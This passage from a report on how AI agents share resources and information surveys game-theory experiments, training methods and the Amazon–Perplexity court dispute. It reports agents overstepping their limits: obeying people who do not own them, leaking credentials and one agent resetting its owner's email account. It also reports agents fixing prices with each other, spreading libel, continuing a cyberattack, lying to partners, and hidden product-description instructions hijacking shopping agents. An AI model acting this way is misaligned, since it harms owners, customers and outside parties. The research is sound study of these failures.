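Liu and colleagues' results fit the second prediction better, at least in long interactions. When models could see 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in models that had only been pretrained, 8 points in those that had then learned to imitate good answers, and 11 points in those that had completed the last stage of training. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which one agent's defection leads the other to withdraw, and neither readily resumes cooperating.

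Most of the decline in cooperation came from training the models to imitate good answers, before any training that rewarded them for pleasing people. But the answers they imitated weren't all from conversations with a single user, and one of the seven families specializes in mathematics. So the study shows that later training affects cooperation, but not that loyalty to one user is the reason. In one family, a later round of training on following instructions partly reversed the decline, although the models still cooperated less when they saw more history.

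A single-decision test can miss the problem. In one round of the public goods game, models that had completed the last stage of training contributed about 9 percentage points more often than models that had only imitated good answers, but this advantage disappeared over 200 rounds.

### Why separate rewards lead to defection

In reinforcement learning, software scores an agent's actions and adjusts the agent so that it takes high-scoring actions more often. Suppose two agents learn this way in the earlier computing-time game, each from its own payoff. An agent that shares earns 3 if the other shares and 0 if the other doesn't. An agent that keeps its time earns 4 if the other shares and 1 if the other doesn't. The table shows what happens as both become less likely to share.

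| Chance that each agent shares | Expected payoff from sharing | Expected payoff from keeping | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Keeping always earns 1 more than sharing, so each adjustment makes both agents keep more often. Each adjustment would help an agent if its partner stayed the same, but the partner is also learning to keep, so the average payoff falls from 2.6 to 1.2. Researchers call this independent learning, because each agent's learning rule treats the other as part of a fixed environment. If the agents meet repeatedly, a partner that punished keeping could make sharing the better choice. But untrained agents rarely punish consistently, and by the time they could learn to, both may have nearly stopped sharing.

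Language models also drift toward defection when trained to maximize their own payoffs. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two agents running on a small Gemma model this way in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, and both ended up defecting. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three games. In their prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially cooperated enough to earn more than greedy players would, but lost that advantage as training went on.

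In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, agents can share or withhold both a fact and a rival resource. Two players each privately receive a rock, paper or scissors hand and then divide ten coins. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message and then claims some of the coins. If the claims total more than ten, the software divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Each player averages 50 per round if all the coins go to whoever values them more, but 27.5 if both always claim everything. Agents that had learned from their own payoffs told each other their hands honestly, but then each claimed all the coins.

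### Apples, wolves and locked boxes

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had studied independent learning in much simpler agents years earlier, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In that paper, sharing is a way of behaving that agents have to learn over many steps, rather than a single choice. In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Firing earns nothing by itself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or a hit removed a rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone.

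In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Agents with larger neural networks behaved more aggressively in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. An agent's default may therefore partly reflect which behavior is easier to learn.

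Agents that gave future rewards more weight also defected more in both games. In the earlier calculation for repeated favors, caring about the future makes helping worthwhile, because a refusal ends the partner's help. In Gathering, however, agents benefited later by first removing the rival and then collecting apples undisturbed.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment gave a clearer example of withholding. In Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues' *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the hiders earned a point at each moment when all of them were hidden and lost one otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes and ramps in the play area. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders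 were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. The seekers could not unlock them, because only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

The seekers eventually learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using. They had no use for these boxes and gained only by keeping them from the seekers. Hiders on the same team divided the work, and teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes than a single hider could. The same training led agents to cooperate with those who shared their reward and to withhold objects from those with the opposite reward.

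### Rewarding agents for each other's success

A designer can counteract the drift by including the partner's payoff in an agent's reward. In the computing-time game, sharing costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. If the partner's payoff counts with weight s, sharing changes the agent's reward by

3s − 1,

so the agent learns to share when s is above one third. Piche and colleagues tried full weight, training agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. They also adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which teaches agents to return favors. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for agents running on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

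| What the agent learned from | With its own kind | With a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards shared almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents exploited them. This training therefore suits a team whose members are all trained the same way, but not an open network where anyone can add an agent.

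Advantage Alignment adjusts how strongly training reinforces each action. It starts with the action's advantage, which is how much better than average it turned out for the agent. It then adds the partner's advantage multiplied by the sum of the agent's own recent advantages. Suppose sharing has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. Leaving out discounting and scaling, if the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the adjusted score is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training encourages sharing. If they add up to −2, the score is −7, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when recent interactions have gone well for it and to stop when they have gone badly.

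Piche and colleagues also tested the trained agents against a new agent that was learning to maximize its own payoff. The new agent couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate. Another learning agent learned to take advantage of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. Sometimes the agent lied about which hand beat which, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the lie. Training models to be agreeable may also make them generous and easily persuaded, but the experiment didn't test this.

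Advantage Alignment doesn't yet work reliably. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behavior. With the same settings, all three runs on an Olmo model broke down, and the model produced garbled text. Training also requires information about every agent's rewards, which competing companies might not share. The agents coped with partners they hadn't trained with, but the researchers trained separate agents for each game, so the results don't show that an agent that learns to return favors with coins would also return them with computing budget.

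A developer can also train a model on examples of the choices it should make, without having it play games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one agent on examples of purely self-interested choices and another on examples that also gave weight to morality. When the moral agent could invest in a partner, it invested nearly everything, and when it was the partner, it returned a large share. But when one player proposed a split and the other could reject it, leaving both with nothing, the two agents behaved almost identically. Both proposed equal splits, and the self-interested agent accepted offers slightly more often. A selfish proposer may offer half to avoid rejection, so a fair offer alone isn't enough to tell which training an agent had.

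### Training with varied partners

Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate without any change to their rewards, if they train with enough different partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with players that followed fixed, randomly chosen rules. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

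The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two learning methods. But they ended up defecting when the researchers told them whom they were facing or had them play only against another learning agent. Training with other agents is therefore not enough, because the agents also needed a reason to predict a partner's responses from its behavior.

Weis and colleagues traced the effect in steps. An agent that faces many unknown partners learns to adapt to each one during the game. This lets a partner take most of the gains through the kind of extortion that de Melo and colleagues scripted. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort the first. When two agents that had learned extortion played each other, each pushed the other towards more cooperation. This resembles grudging sharing more than generosity, since each agent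 gives because the other has made giving worthwhile.

The same ability to influence a partner can do harm. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained an agent to account for how its partner would learn from game to game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent steered its partner into cooperating while the agent itself defected. In games where both players wanted the same outcome, it steered its partner towards a better result for both. An agent that keeps learning from its rewards while deployed may therefore pick up habits its partners prefer, whether or not they benefit its user.

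These experiments used small networks or small language models in games with only a few options. They don't show that a leading model already trained on a large amount of human text would learn to cooperate in the same way, or that cooperation learned in the prisoner's dilemma would carry over to managing a clinic calendar.

### How far instructions go

Prompts can change how much agents cooperate, and changing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. They varied one word in the prompt to request an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and GPT-4o turned each strategy into a program. GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with one another 99 percent of the time, about as often as its cooperative ones. Its aggressive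 strategies cooperated 26 to 30 percent of the time.

The neutral strategies come close to a default. Most opened by cooperating and then roughly copied the other player's last move. Willis and colleagues suspected that training on human values had caused this preference. The comparisons of pretrained and finished models suggest that at least some of the preference comes from human text.

The setting described in the prompt mattered too. In one scenario, academic scientists could share findings with a colleague or hide them, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. When the researchers changed the scientists to commercial engineers, the refusals stopped. The choice was similar, but people expect openness from scientists and secrecy from companies, and the model's behavior followed that expectation.

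Instructions also affect which agents survive. The researchers simulated groups of 12 players in which successful players were more likely to be copied. When each attitude started with the same number of players, the aggressive one took over in 14 percent of GPT-4o's simulations and 4 percent of Claude's. When eight of the 12 started out aggressive, the figures rose to 66 and 36 percent. Asking the models to criticize and improve their strategies beforehand made the aggressive ones more successful, partly because they cooperated more.

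In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either "collective" or "selfish" strategies. When simulated users copied the choices of more successful users, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups, and everyone did badly. One likely reason is that agents get back less of what they contribute in larger groups. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, an agent that contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of four, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Instructions to cooperate can set an agent's starting behavior, but they won't last if users get better results from selfish ones.

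Some behavior is hard to produce with a prompt. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to return cooperation and punish defection, which worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games about dividing items, where it is harder to tell what counts as cooperation. A general instruction to cooperate also wasn't enough to make many of Yadav and colleagues' agents do so.

### Whether a model has a default of its own

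The best evidence for a stable trait is that the larger Claude models behaved very similarly across Affonso's games, including in the last round, when most players stop cooperating. GPT-5 Nano was just as consistent in the other direction, so models clearly have different tendencies in the same game.

But small changes can outweigh those tendencies. Liu and colleagues gave models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that another was almost certain. Expecting another round raised restraint with a common resource by 15 points on average but hardly changed contributions to a common pot. In Willis and colleagues' first study, replacing a tenth of all moves with the opposite move cut what Claude's cooperative strategies earned together from 2.99 points a round to 2.07, because the strategies retaliated against accidental moves. Centre for Human Progress'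 *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites tests in which four leading models changed up to 22 percent of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order.

A default is therefore best understood as what a particular model does with a particular prompt in a particular setting. Training makes some responses more likely. The effects of extra reasoning also varied by model and game, which is consistent with this view. If the owner of the overnight cluster replaced the agents' model, or just showed the agents a longer log of who had cancelled whose jobs, last month's test of how well they shared would no longer be a reliable guide to their behavior.

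## When sharing harms users or outsiders

Most experiments on cooperation score agents higher the more they share. This makes sense in Yadav and colleagues' company, where all ten agents work for one employer and none of the information is secret. One instruction that raised output there told agents to send others whatever they request. But an agent that followed the same instruction while holding a customer's password would give the password to anyone who asked.

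An agent should withhold a resource when it belongs to a user who hasn't agreed to share it, or when the recipient is likely to misuse it. Sharing can also be wrong when both sides agree to it and trust each other, because people outside the exchange may be harmed.

### What a user has agreed to share

On the overnight cluster, Rosa told her agent to postpone her job if resources were short that night, so it can rightly offer her tokens to the other agents. Nadia gave her agent no such permission, so if it gave up tokens for Viktor's paper, it would be giving away something that belongs to her.

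Agents need to take more care with information, because part of a message may be useful to others while the rest is private. Suppose Rosa had mentioned that she would be in hospital until Friday. The other agents need to know that her job can wait, but not why. Repeating her whole message would share too much, but withholding all of it would waste the budget.

A user also can't take back a fact once an agent has shared it, because the recipient can keep copying it and passing it on. Changing a password makes the leaked one useless, but a user has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

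The risk of sharing also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose an access key would save another agent work worth 20, and each agent that sees the key has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing it, which would lose the owner 10,000. Sending the key privately to one agent has an expected loss of 10, less than the 20 it saves. Posting it on a board that 100 agents read has an expected loss of about 950, because the chance that at least one of them misuses it is 9.5 percent.

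Even the private message looks worthwhile only when everyone's gains and losses are added together. The other agent's user gets the 20, while the owner of the key bears the risk, so the agent should ask the owner first. The agent will also have trouble estimating the risk. Anthropic points out that agents currently enter a market without a reputation to lose, and that no colleague remembers how they behaved last time.

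### Requests from people who aren't the owner

An agent has to know whose wishes count before it can tell what it may share. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to try to break six agents over two weeks in February 2026. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, the person who had set it up and controlled it. The agents ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, and could use email, files and a chat server where their owners, other people and sometimes other agents could talk to them.

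The agents disclosed sensitive information and followed orders from people who didn't own them. They were also vulnerable to impersonation. A display name on a chat server doesn't prove who is writing, so an agent that shares secrets only with its owner still needs a way to verify who that is.

In one case, a researcher named Natalie gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent that belonged to a man named Chris, and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked Ash to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account as a last resort. She approved this twice. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, but did not properly check that the password was gone.

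Ash withheld the password, as Natalie had asked, but gave up something that belonged to Chris to do so. It could have told her it could not delete the email, or asked Chris before the reset. An agent that promises a stranger confidentiality takes on a duty its owner never agreed to, and keeping that promise may use up the owner's resources.

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The participants were trying to cause failures, and one success was enough for a case study. The researchers also went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software they used, which says its agents aren't meant to deal with several users. But someone who connected such an agent to a group chat would be making the same mistake.

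### Secrets among agents that need help

Other agents can also put pressure on an agent. In a preliminary experiment, the AI Alignment Foundation told agents to keep a credential, such as a password or access key, private. Agents posted the credential in 2 percent of 43 trials on an ordinary question board, and in 15 percent of 181 trials when their peers made help conditional.

When peers help only agents that offer them something, they gain leverage, because an agent that offers nothing may have to do without their help. Piche and colleagues deliberately trained their agents to return favors, and this habit could make a leak more likely in that situation. An agent with the habit responds to help, or the prospect of help, by giving something of its own, and the most valuable thing it has may be a secret.

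The rates are uncertain. Two percent of 43 trials is one leak, so the true rate on the ordinary board could plausibly be as high as 12 percent. The foundation also found large differences between models, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. If five models had equal numbers of trials, an average of 15 percent could mean that one model leaked in three-quarters of its trials and the other four never did. A designer would have to test the particular model under the kind of pressure it will face in use.

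Longer contact with other agents also seems to be a risk. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month of interaction among thousands of agents on a network of this kind, under varying degrees of social pressure. Agents violated privacy more when the researchers tested them over many social exchanges instead of one.

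The chance of a leak would rise with the number of exchanges even if agents stayed equally careful throughout. An agent that leaks a secret in one of every 200 exchanges has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a one-exchange test, but about a 63 percent chance of leaking it at least once over 200 exchanges. To find out whether social pressure makes agents more careless, researchers would need to compare leak rates per exchange. The risk across all exchanges matters more to the person whose secret it is, though, and the usual one-question safety test greatly underestimates it.

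### Sellers that agree on a price

Agents can cooperate in ways that harm other people even when they keep all their users' secrets and do exactly as instructed. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each experiment had three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximize its own profit.

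Suppose the wholesale price is 10, and 100 customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller, splitting equally if sellers tie. If four sellers all charge 14, each sells 25 items and earns 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13 gets all 100 customers and earns 300. The others then have to cut their prices too, and this continues until the price is close to 10 and nobody earns much. If the sellers agree to stay at 14 instead, they earn 400 in total, and the customers pay 400 more than they would at a price of 10.

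The sellers therefore face a social dilemma in which undercutting the others counts as defecting, but customers lose when the sellers cooperate. Anthropic's agents quickly cooperated when they had a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate how to divide the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

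A selfish seller has reason to keep such an agreement if it expects to meet the others again. Undercutting them slightly wins it almost the whole profit of the market for one round. If they then respond by dropping their prices to the wholesale price for good, it earns nothing afterwards. With n sellers, and d again as the weight a seller gives to the next round, keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

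d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is two-thirds for three sellers and seven-eighths for eight. Larger groups should find it harder to keep prices high, because each seller gets a smaller share of the profit and has more to gain by taking all of it. Anthropic doesn't report results separately by group size.

Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. A public list helps customers compare prices, but it also shows sellers when a competitor has undercut them, so they can retaliate immediately. A designer who bans private messages between sellers therefore can't assume that the sellers will compete.

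Anthropic calls the second result collusion, but fierce competition also pushes sellers to the same price. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the matched price stayed above the wholesale price, and Anthropic doesn't report that. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence of collusion, because the agents stated what they were doing.

Asking users for permission wouldn't solve this problem, since a shop owner may welcome the higher profit. The owner could still be in legal trouble, because most countries prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices. The same message would be ordinary between two branches of one company. An agent that sells for a company therefore needs to know which of the agents it talks to represent competitors, and it should keep its pricing plans from them even when sharing them would be profitable.

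### Help at the expense of people who are absent

*The Helpful Agent Problem* found that even ordinary help between agents sometimes harmed teams that weren't present. It also found that agents stopped doing unrequested favors when their own work budgets were tight.

An agent deciding whether to help usually hears only from the agent that will benefit. Suppose the helper loses 1 by doing a favor and the recipient gains 3. Together they gain 2, and they could trade such favors for months, each with good reason to see the other as very cooperative. But if every favor also makes two absent teams lose 2 each, the whole organization loses 2 each time. Repeated contact makes cooperation stable among selfish agents, and it would keep this arrangement stable too, because the teams that lose can't retaliate until they find out.

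Information that agents share can also hurt the person it is about. Shapira and colleagues saw agents pass libelous material to one another. If one agent invents an accusation and five others repeat it, a seventh may mistake them for six independent sources, and the accused person has no agent in the conversation to object.

Agents can also encourage one another to do things they shouldn't. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, in an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, agents reasoned that they should continue a cyberattack because their peers had already begun it.

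### Why companies shut out other companies' agents

A company's website or service is also a resource, and the company may not want every agent to use it. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been fighting publicly over this since November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes a tool that shops on Amazon as its users want, but against Amazon's wishes.

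Amazon has called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Stores have a reasonable security argument for keeping such tools out. A shopping agent works inside a customer's account, which may hold addresses, past orders and a saved card. It also reads product descriptions written by strangers, which could contain hidden instructions to buy something or reveal an address. Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed people who didn't own them, which shows why a store might worry. If the agent then buys the wrong thing, the customer will probably ask the store for a refund.

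But the account belongs to the customer, who can decide how much risk to take with it. A store can also limit the damage without a ban, for example by asking the customer to confirm each purchase. A ban could make the store less secure, because agents it would otherwise recognize might pose as ordinary browsers, and then the store couldn't tell which orders to check.

Competition gives a store further reasons to refuse agents. The store has paid to build a catalog and collect reviews, and another company's agent can use them to find a product, then buy it elsewhere. The agent also doesn't look at ads. Suppose a store earns $5 on each order and another $3 from the ads a customer sees, but only the $5 when an agent places the order. If 40 of the store's 100 customers would use an agent, admitting agents cuts its income from $800 to $680. If the store blocks agents, it loses $8 for each customer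 who leaves, so blocking is worse than admitting them if more than 15 of the 40 leave.

By this reasoning, stores will tend to block agents when customers can't easily replace them, and admit agents when they have strong competitors. A small shop might advertise that it welcomes agents, to attract customers whose agents a larger store has turned away. A store's choice can change as agents become more popular, because more customers would probably leave over a ban.

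The main competition argument against blocking independent shopping agents is that a large store could use it to favor its own products. If customers can shop there only with the store's own assistant, the store decides which offers they see, and an independent agent can't tell them that the same item is cheaper elsewhere. Amazon has an interest of this kind because it wants to be its customers' shopping assistant even outside its own site, according to an article linked in Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026). But an independent assistant may not be neutral either, since its maker could take payments from other stores for sending them customers.

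### The courts and Perplexity's shopping agent

In March 2026 Amazon won a court order temporarily barring Perplexity's shopping tools from its platform, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). Amazon had argued that the tools "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win on that claim, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

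The court reasoned that when a customer sends an agent to Amazon, the customer accesses the site, not Perplexity, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. This treats the agent more like a browser than a visitor from a rival company. The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

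Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users while the lawsuit continues.

Rijo concludes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them block. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a decision about a temporary ban, in which the judges assessed how likely one claim was to succeed and didn't decide the case. Lifting the ban also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site easy for agents to use. If the law treats an agent as if it were its user, that settles only whether the agent may access the site. A customer's permission to shop doesn't cover everything an agent might do there, such as copying the store's prices for a competitor.

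## How to design systems in which agents share

After deciding what agents may share, a designer still has to get them to share it. How to do that depends on why an agent would otherwise hold back. The agent may be indifferent to others, lose something by sharing, lack information, not know whose need comes first, or distrust the recipient. A bonus can motivate an indifferent agent, but it won't help Nadia's agent judge whether her launch decision matters more than Viktor's paper.

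### Giving indifferent agents a reason to share

In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, offering a bonus for each piece of information sent raised most models' output, and so did giving them explicit steps to follow. But paying per piece is risky, because an agent could earn money by sending everything it holds to everyone. A designer could instead pay only for pieces that help to complete a task. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose tracing credit along a chain of agents, so that an agent would also earn something when its information reached the user through two or three others. They haven't tested this, and it would need reliable records of which agents used which information.

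Another approach is to make agents care about the group, much as training on the sum of all payoffs does. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all agents. In the computing-time game, such an agent shares when λ is at least 1/2.

Huang and colleagues estimated λ for five models from the choices they made in simple games when they weren't told whether to be selfish or generous. GPT-4o's choices implied a value of about 4 or more. The estimates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast were close to zero. A designer using those four shouldn't count on them to show concern for others unprompted, at least in tasks that look like one-round games.

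### Four ways to make cooperation pay

When an agent loses something by sharing, the designer can change the situation instead of the agent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own payoffs. Six models played one another in four games, and each was told to maximize its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

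In the first arrangement, repetition, the same two agents keep playing, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 and its partner gains 2, so by the earlier formula for repeated favors, cooperating is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

Under a reputation system, agents change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. An agent that defects gains 1 immediately. If the defection stays on its record for three rounds and its new partners refuse to cooperate in those rounds, the agent expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95.

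A mediator is a third party that can choose on an agent's behalf, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. A good rule is to cooperate if both agents delegate their choice, and to defect if only one does. If A and B both delegate, A gets a payoff of 2. If B delegates but A plays for itself, the mediator defects on B's behalf, so A gets at most 1. Whatever B does, delegating is never worse for A than playing for itself. But if the mediator also cooperated when only B delegated, A could play for itself, defect and get 3.

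A contract changes the payoffs through transfers between the agents. Suppose both sign a contract that whoever defects gives the other 2 points. The table shows the payoffs, with agent A's first.

| What the agents do | No contract | Defectors pay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Only B cooperates | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

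With the contract, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Any transfer above 1 point would work, because defecting gains an agent only 1. Both agents have reason to sign, since they can then expect 2 points each instead of 1. If both cooperate, neither transfers any points.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can sustain cooperation among selfish agents, as long as repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputation records are complete enough. But universal defection is also stable, so the proof doesn't show what real models will do.

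### How the models responded

In the experiment, the agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and the group then voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The table gives each model's average payoff across the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a game in which two sellers can undercut each other. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first reputation column covers a partner's own record, and the second adds the records of its past partners, their partners and so on.

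| Model | No arrangement | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, fuller record | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 38 | 27 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9 | 63 | 28 | 15 | 87 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13 | 65 | 20 | 9 | 85 | 114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 33 | 28 | 76 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 58 | 78 |
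| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 | 70 | 80 |

These scores measure how well a model did, which also depends on its partners. GPT-4o scored below zero without an arrangement because it cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the other models nearly always defected. The Gemini models scored above 100 with contracts because they also collected payments from other players.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated about 10 percent of the time with no arrangement, 77 percent with repetition, 41 and 36 percent with the two kinds of reputation, 83 percent with a mediator and 84 percent with a contract. These rates follow from the average payoffs, because each choice to cooperate adds 1 point to the pair's total. In the repeated games, earlier rounds count more toward the rate.

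Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to mediators even when delegating was the best choice.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to whichever models earn the most. Without an arrangement, the average score fell from 7 to 2 as GPT-4o disappeared. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to 99 or 100. Earlier experiments had found that copying successful agents can spread selfishness, but here the rules had changed which agents succeeded. The simulation only changed how common the six models were and didn't include new agents trained to find loopholes.

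The ranking could also change with a different design. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, says the experiment tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, and that agents had no shared standard for judging a partner's record. Tewolde also warns that arrangements that help agents cooperate could help them collude. For example, the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment could have used a contract to fine anyone who cut prices.

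### Why changing partners weakens cooperation

With a fixed partner, an agent that defects has an 80 percent chance of facing the same partner again in the next round. If it instead draws a partner from 100 others each round, that chance falls to 0.8 percent, far below the 50 percent needed to make cooperation worthwhile. A public record can restore the threat of retaliation, but only if strangers read it and respond sensibly.

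A record can be hard to interpret. Suppose A defects against B because B has cheated others. A's next partner sees the defection but may not know what B had done, so it may assume A is a cheat and defect too. The fuller record includes B's earlier actions, but agents cooperated less when they had it.

In the games with changing partners, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so cooperating earned little reward. Models other than Gemini often defected in the first round of the public goods and undercutting games, which gave many agents a bad record from the start. Reputation scored 67 in the trust game but only 4 in the undercutting game.

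The models seem to have had more trouble with reading the records than with the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, shortening the fuller record from three rounds to two raised the cooperation rate from 36 to 54 percent. A designer might therefore do better to give agents a short summary, such as how often another agent has returned a favor, than a complete history.

### What a contract leaves out

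A contract can tie payments only to what someone can check. An agreement to share computing time, for example, might record that an agent gave up a block, but not that the agent chose the hour when the block was least useful.

Huang and colleagues tested this weakness in a prisoner's dilemma where agents also chose between high and low effort. The contract could depend on whether an agent cooperated, but not on its effort. The table shows five models' average scores, out of 100, for reaching the best joint outcome.

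| What the researchers told the agents | No agreement | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximize the group's payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated 82 percent of the time but often made little effort. Scores ranged from 1 for GPT-4o to 61 for Gemma 4 31B. When the researchers did not ask agents to be selfish or generous, an unenforced agreement worked about as well as an enforced one. So models that show no concern for others in a one-round game may still keep a promise. Designers may gain a lot by having them discuss and agree on terms first.

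Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts aren't enough and that agents must care about others. They also prove that no contract can achieve the best result in certain situations, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that the best outcome is sometimes unstable for selfish agents under every available contract. The perfect scores in the last row are also unsurprising, because the researchers measured what they had instructed those agents to maximize.

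A second experiment, based on the shared lake, showed that agents can also write bad contracts. Even when the fish grew back at a known rate, agents set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain. Enforced contracts made the fish last somewhat longer but didn't raise the total catch. When a limit was needlessly strict, agents renegotiated it in only 12 percent of rounds. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28 percent of rounds, although the software blocked them.

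Generous agents also need protection from selfish ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might one day verify one another's values before working together. Punishment is another possible defense, but agents can waste more on punishing one another than they gain from cooperating, as agents running o3-mini did.

### Supplying missing information

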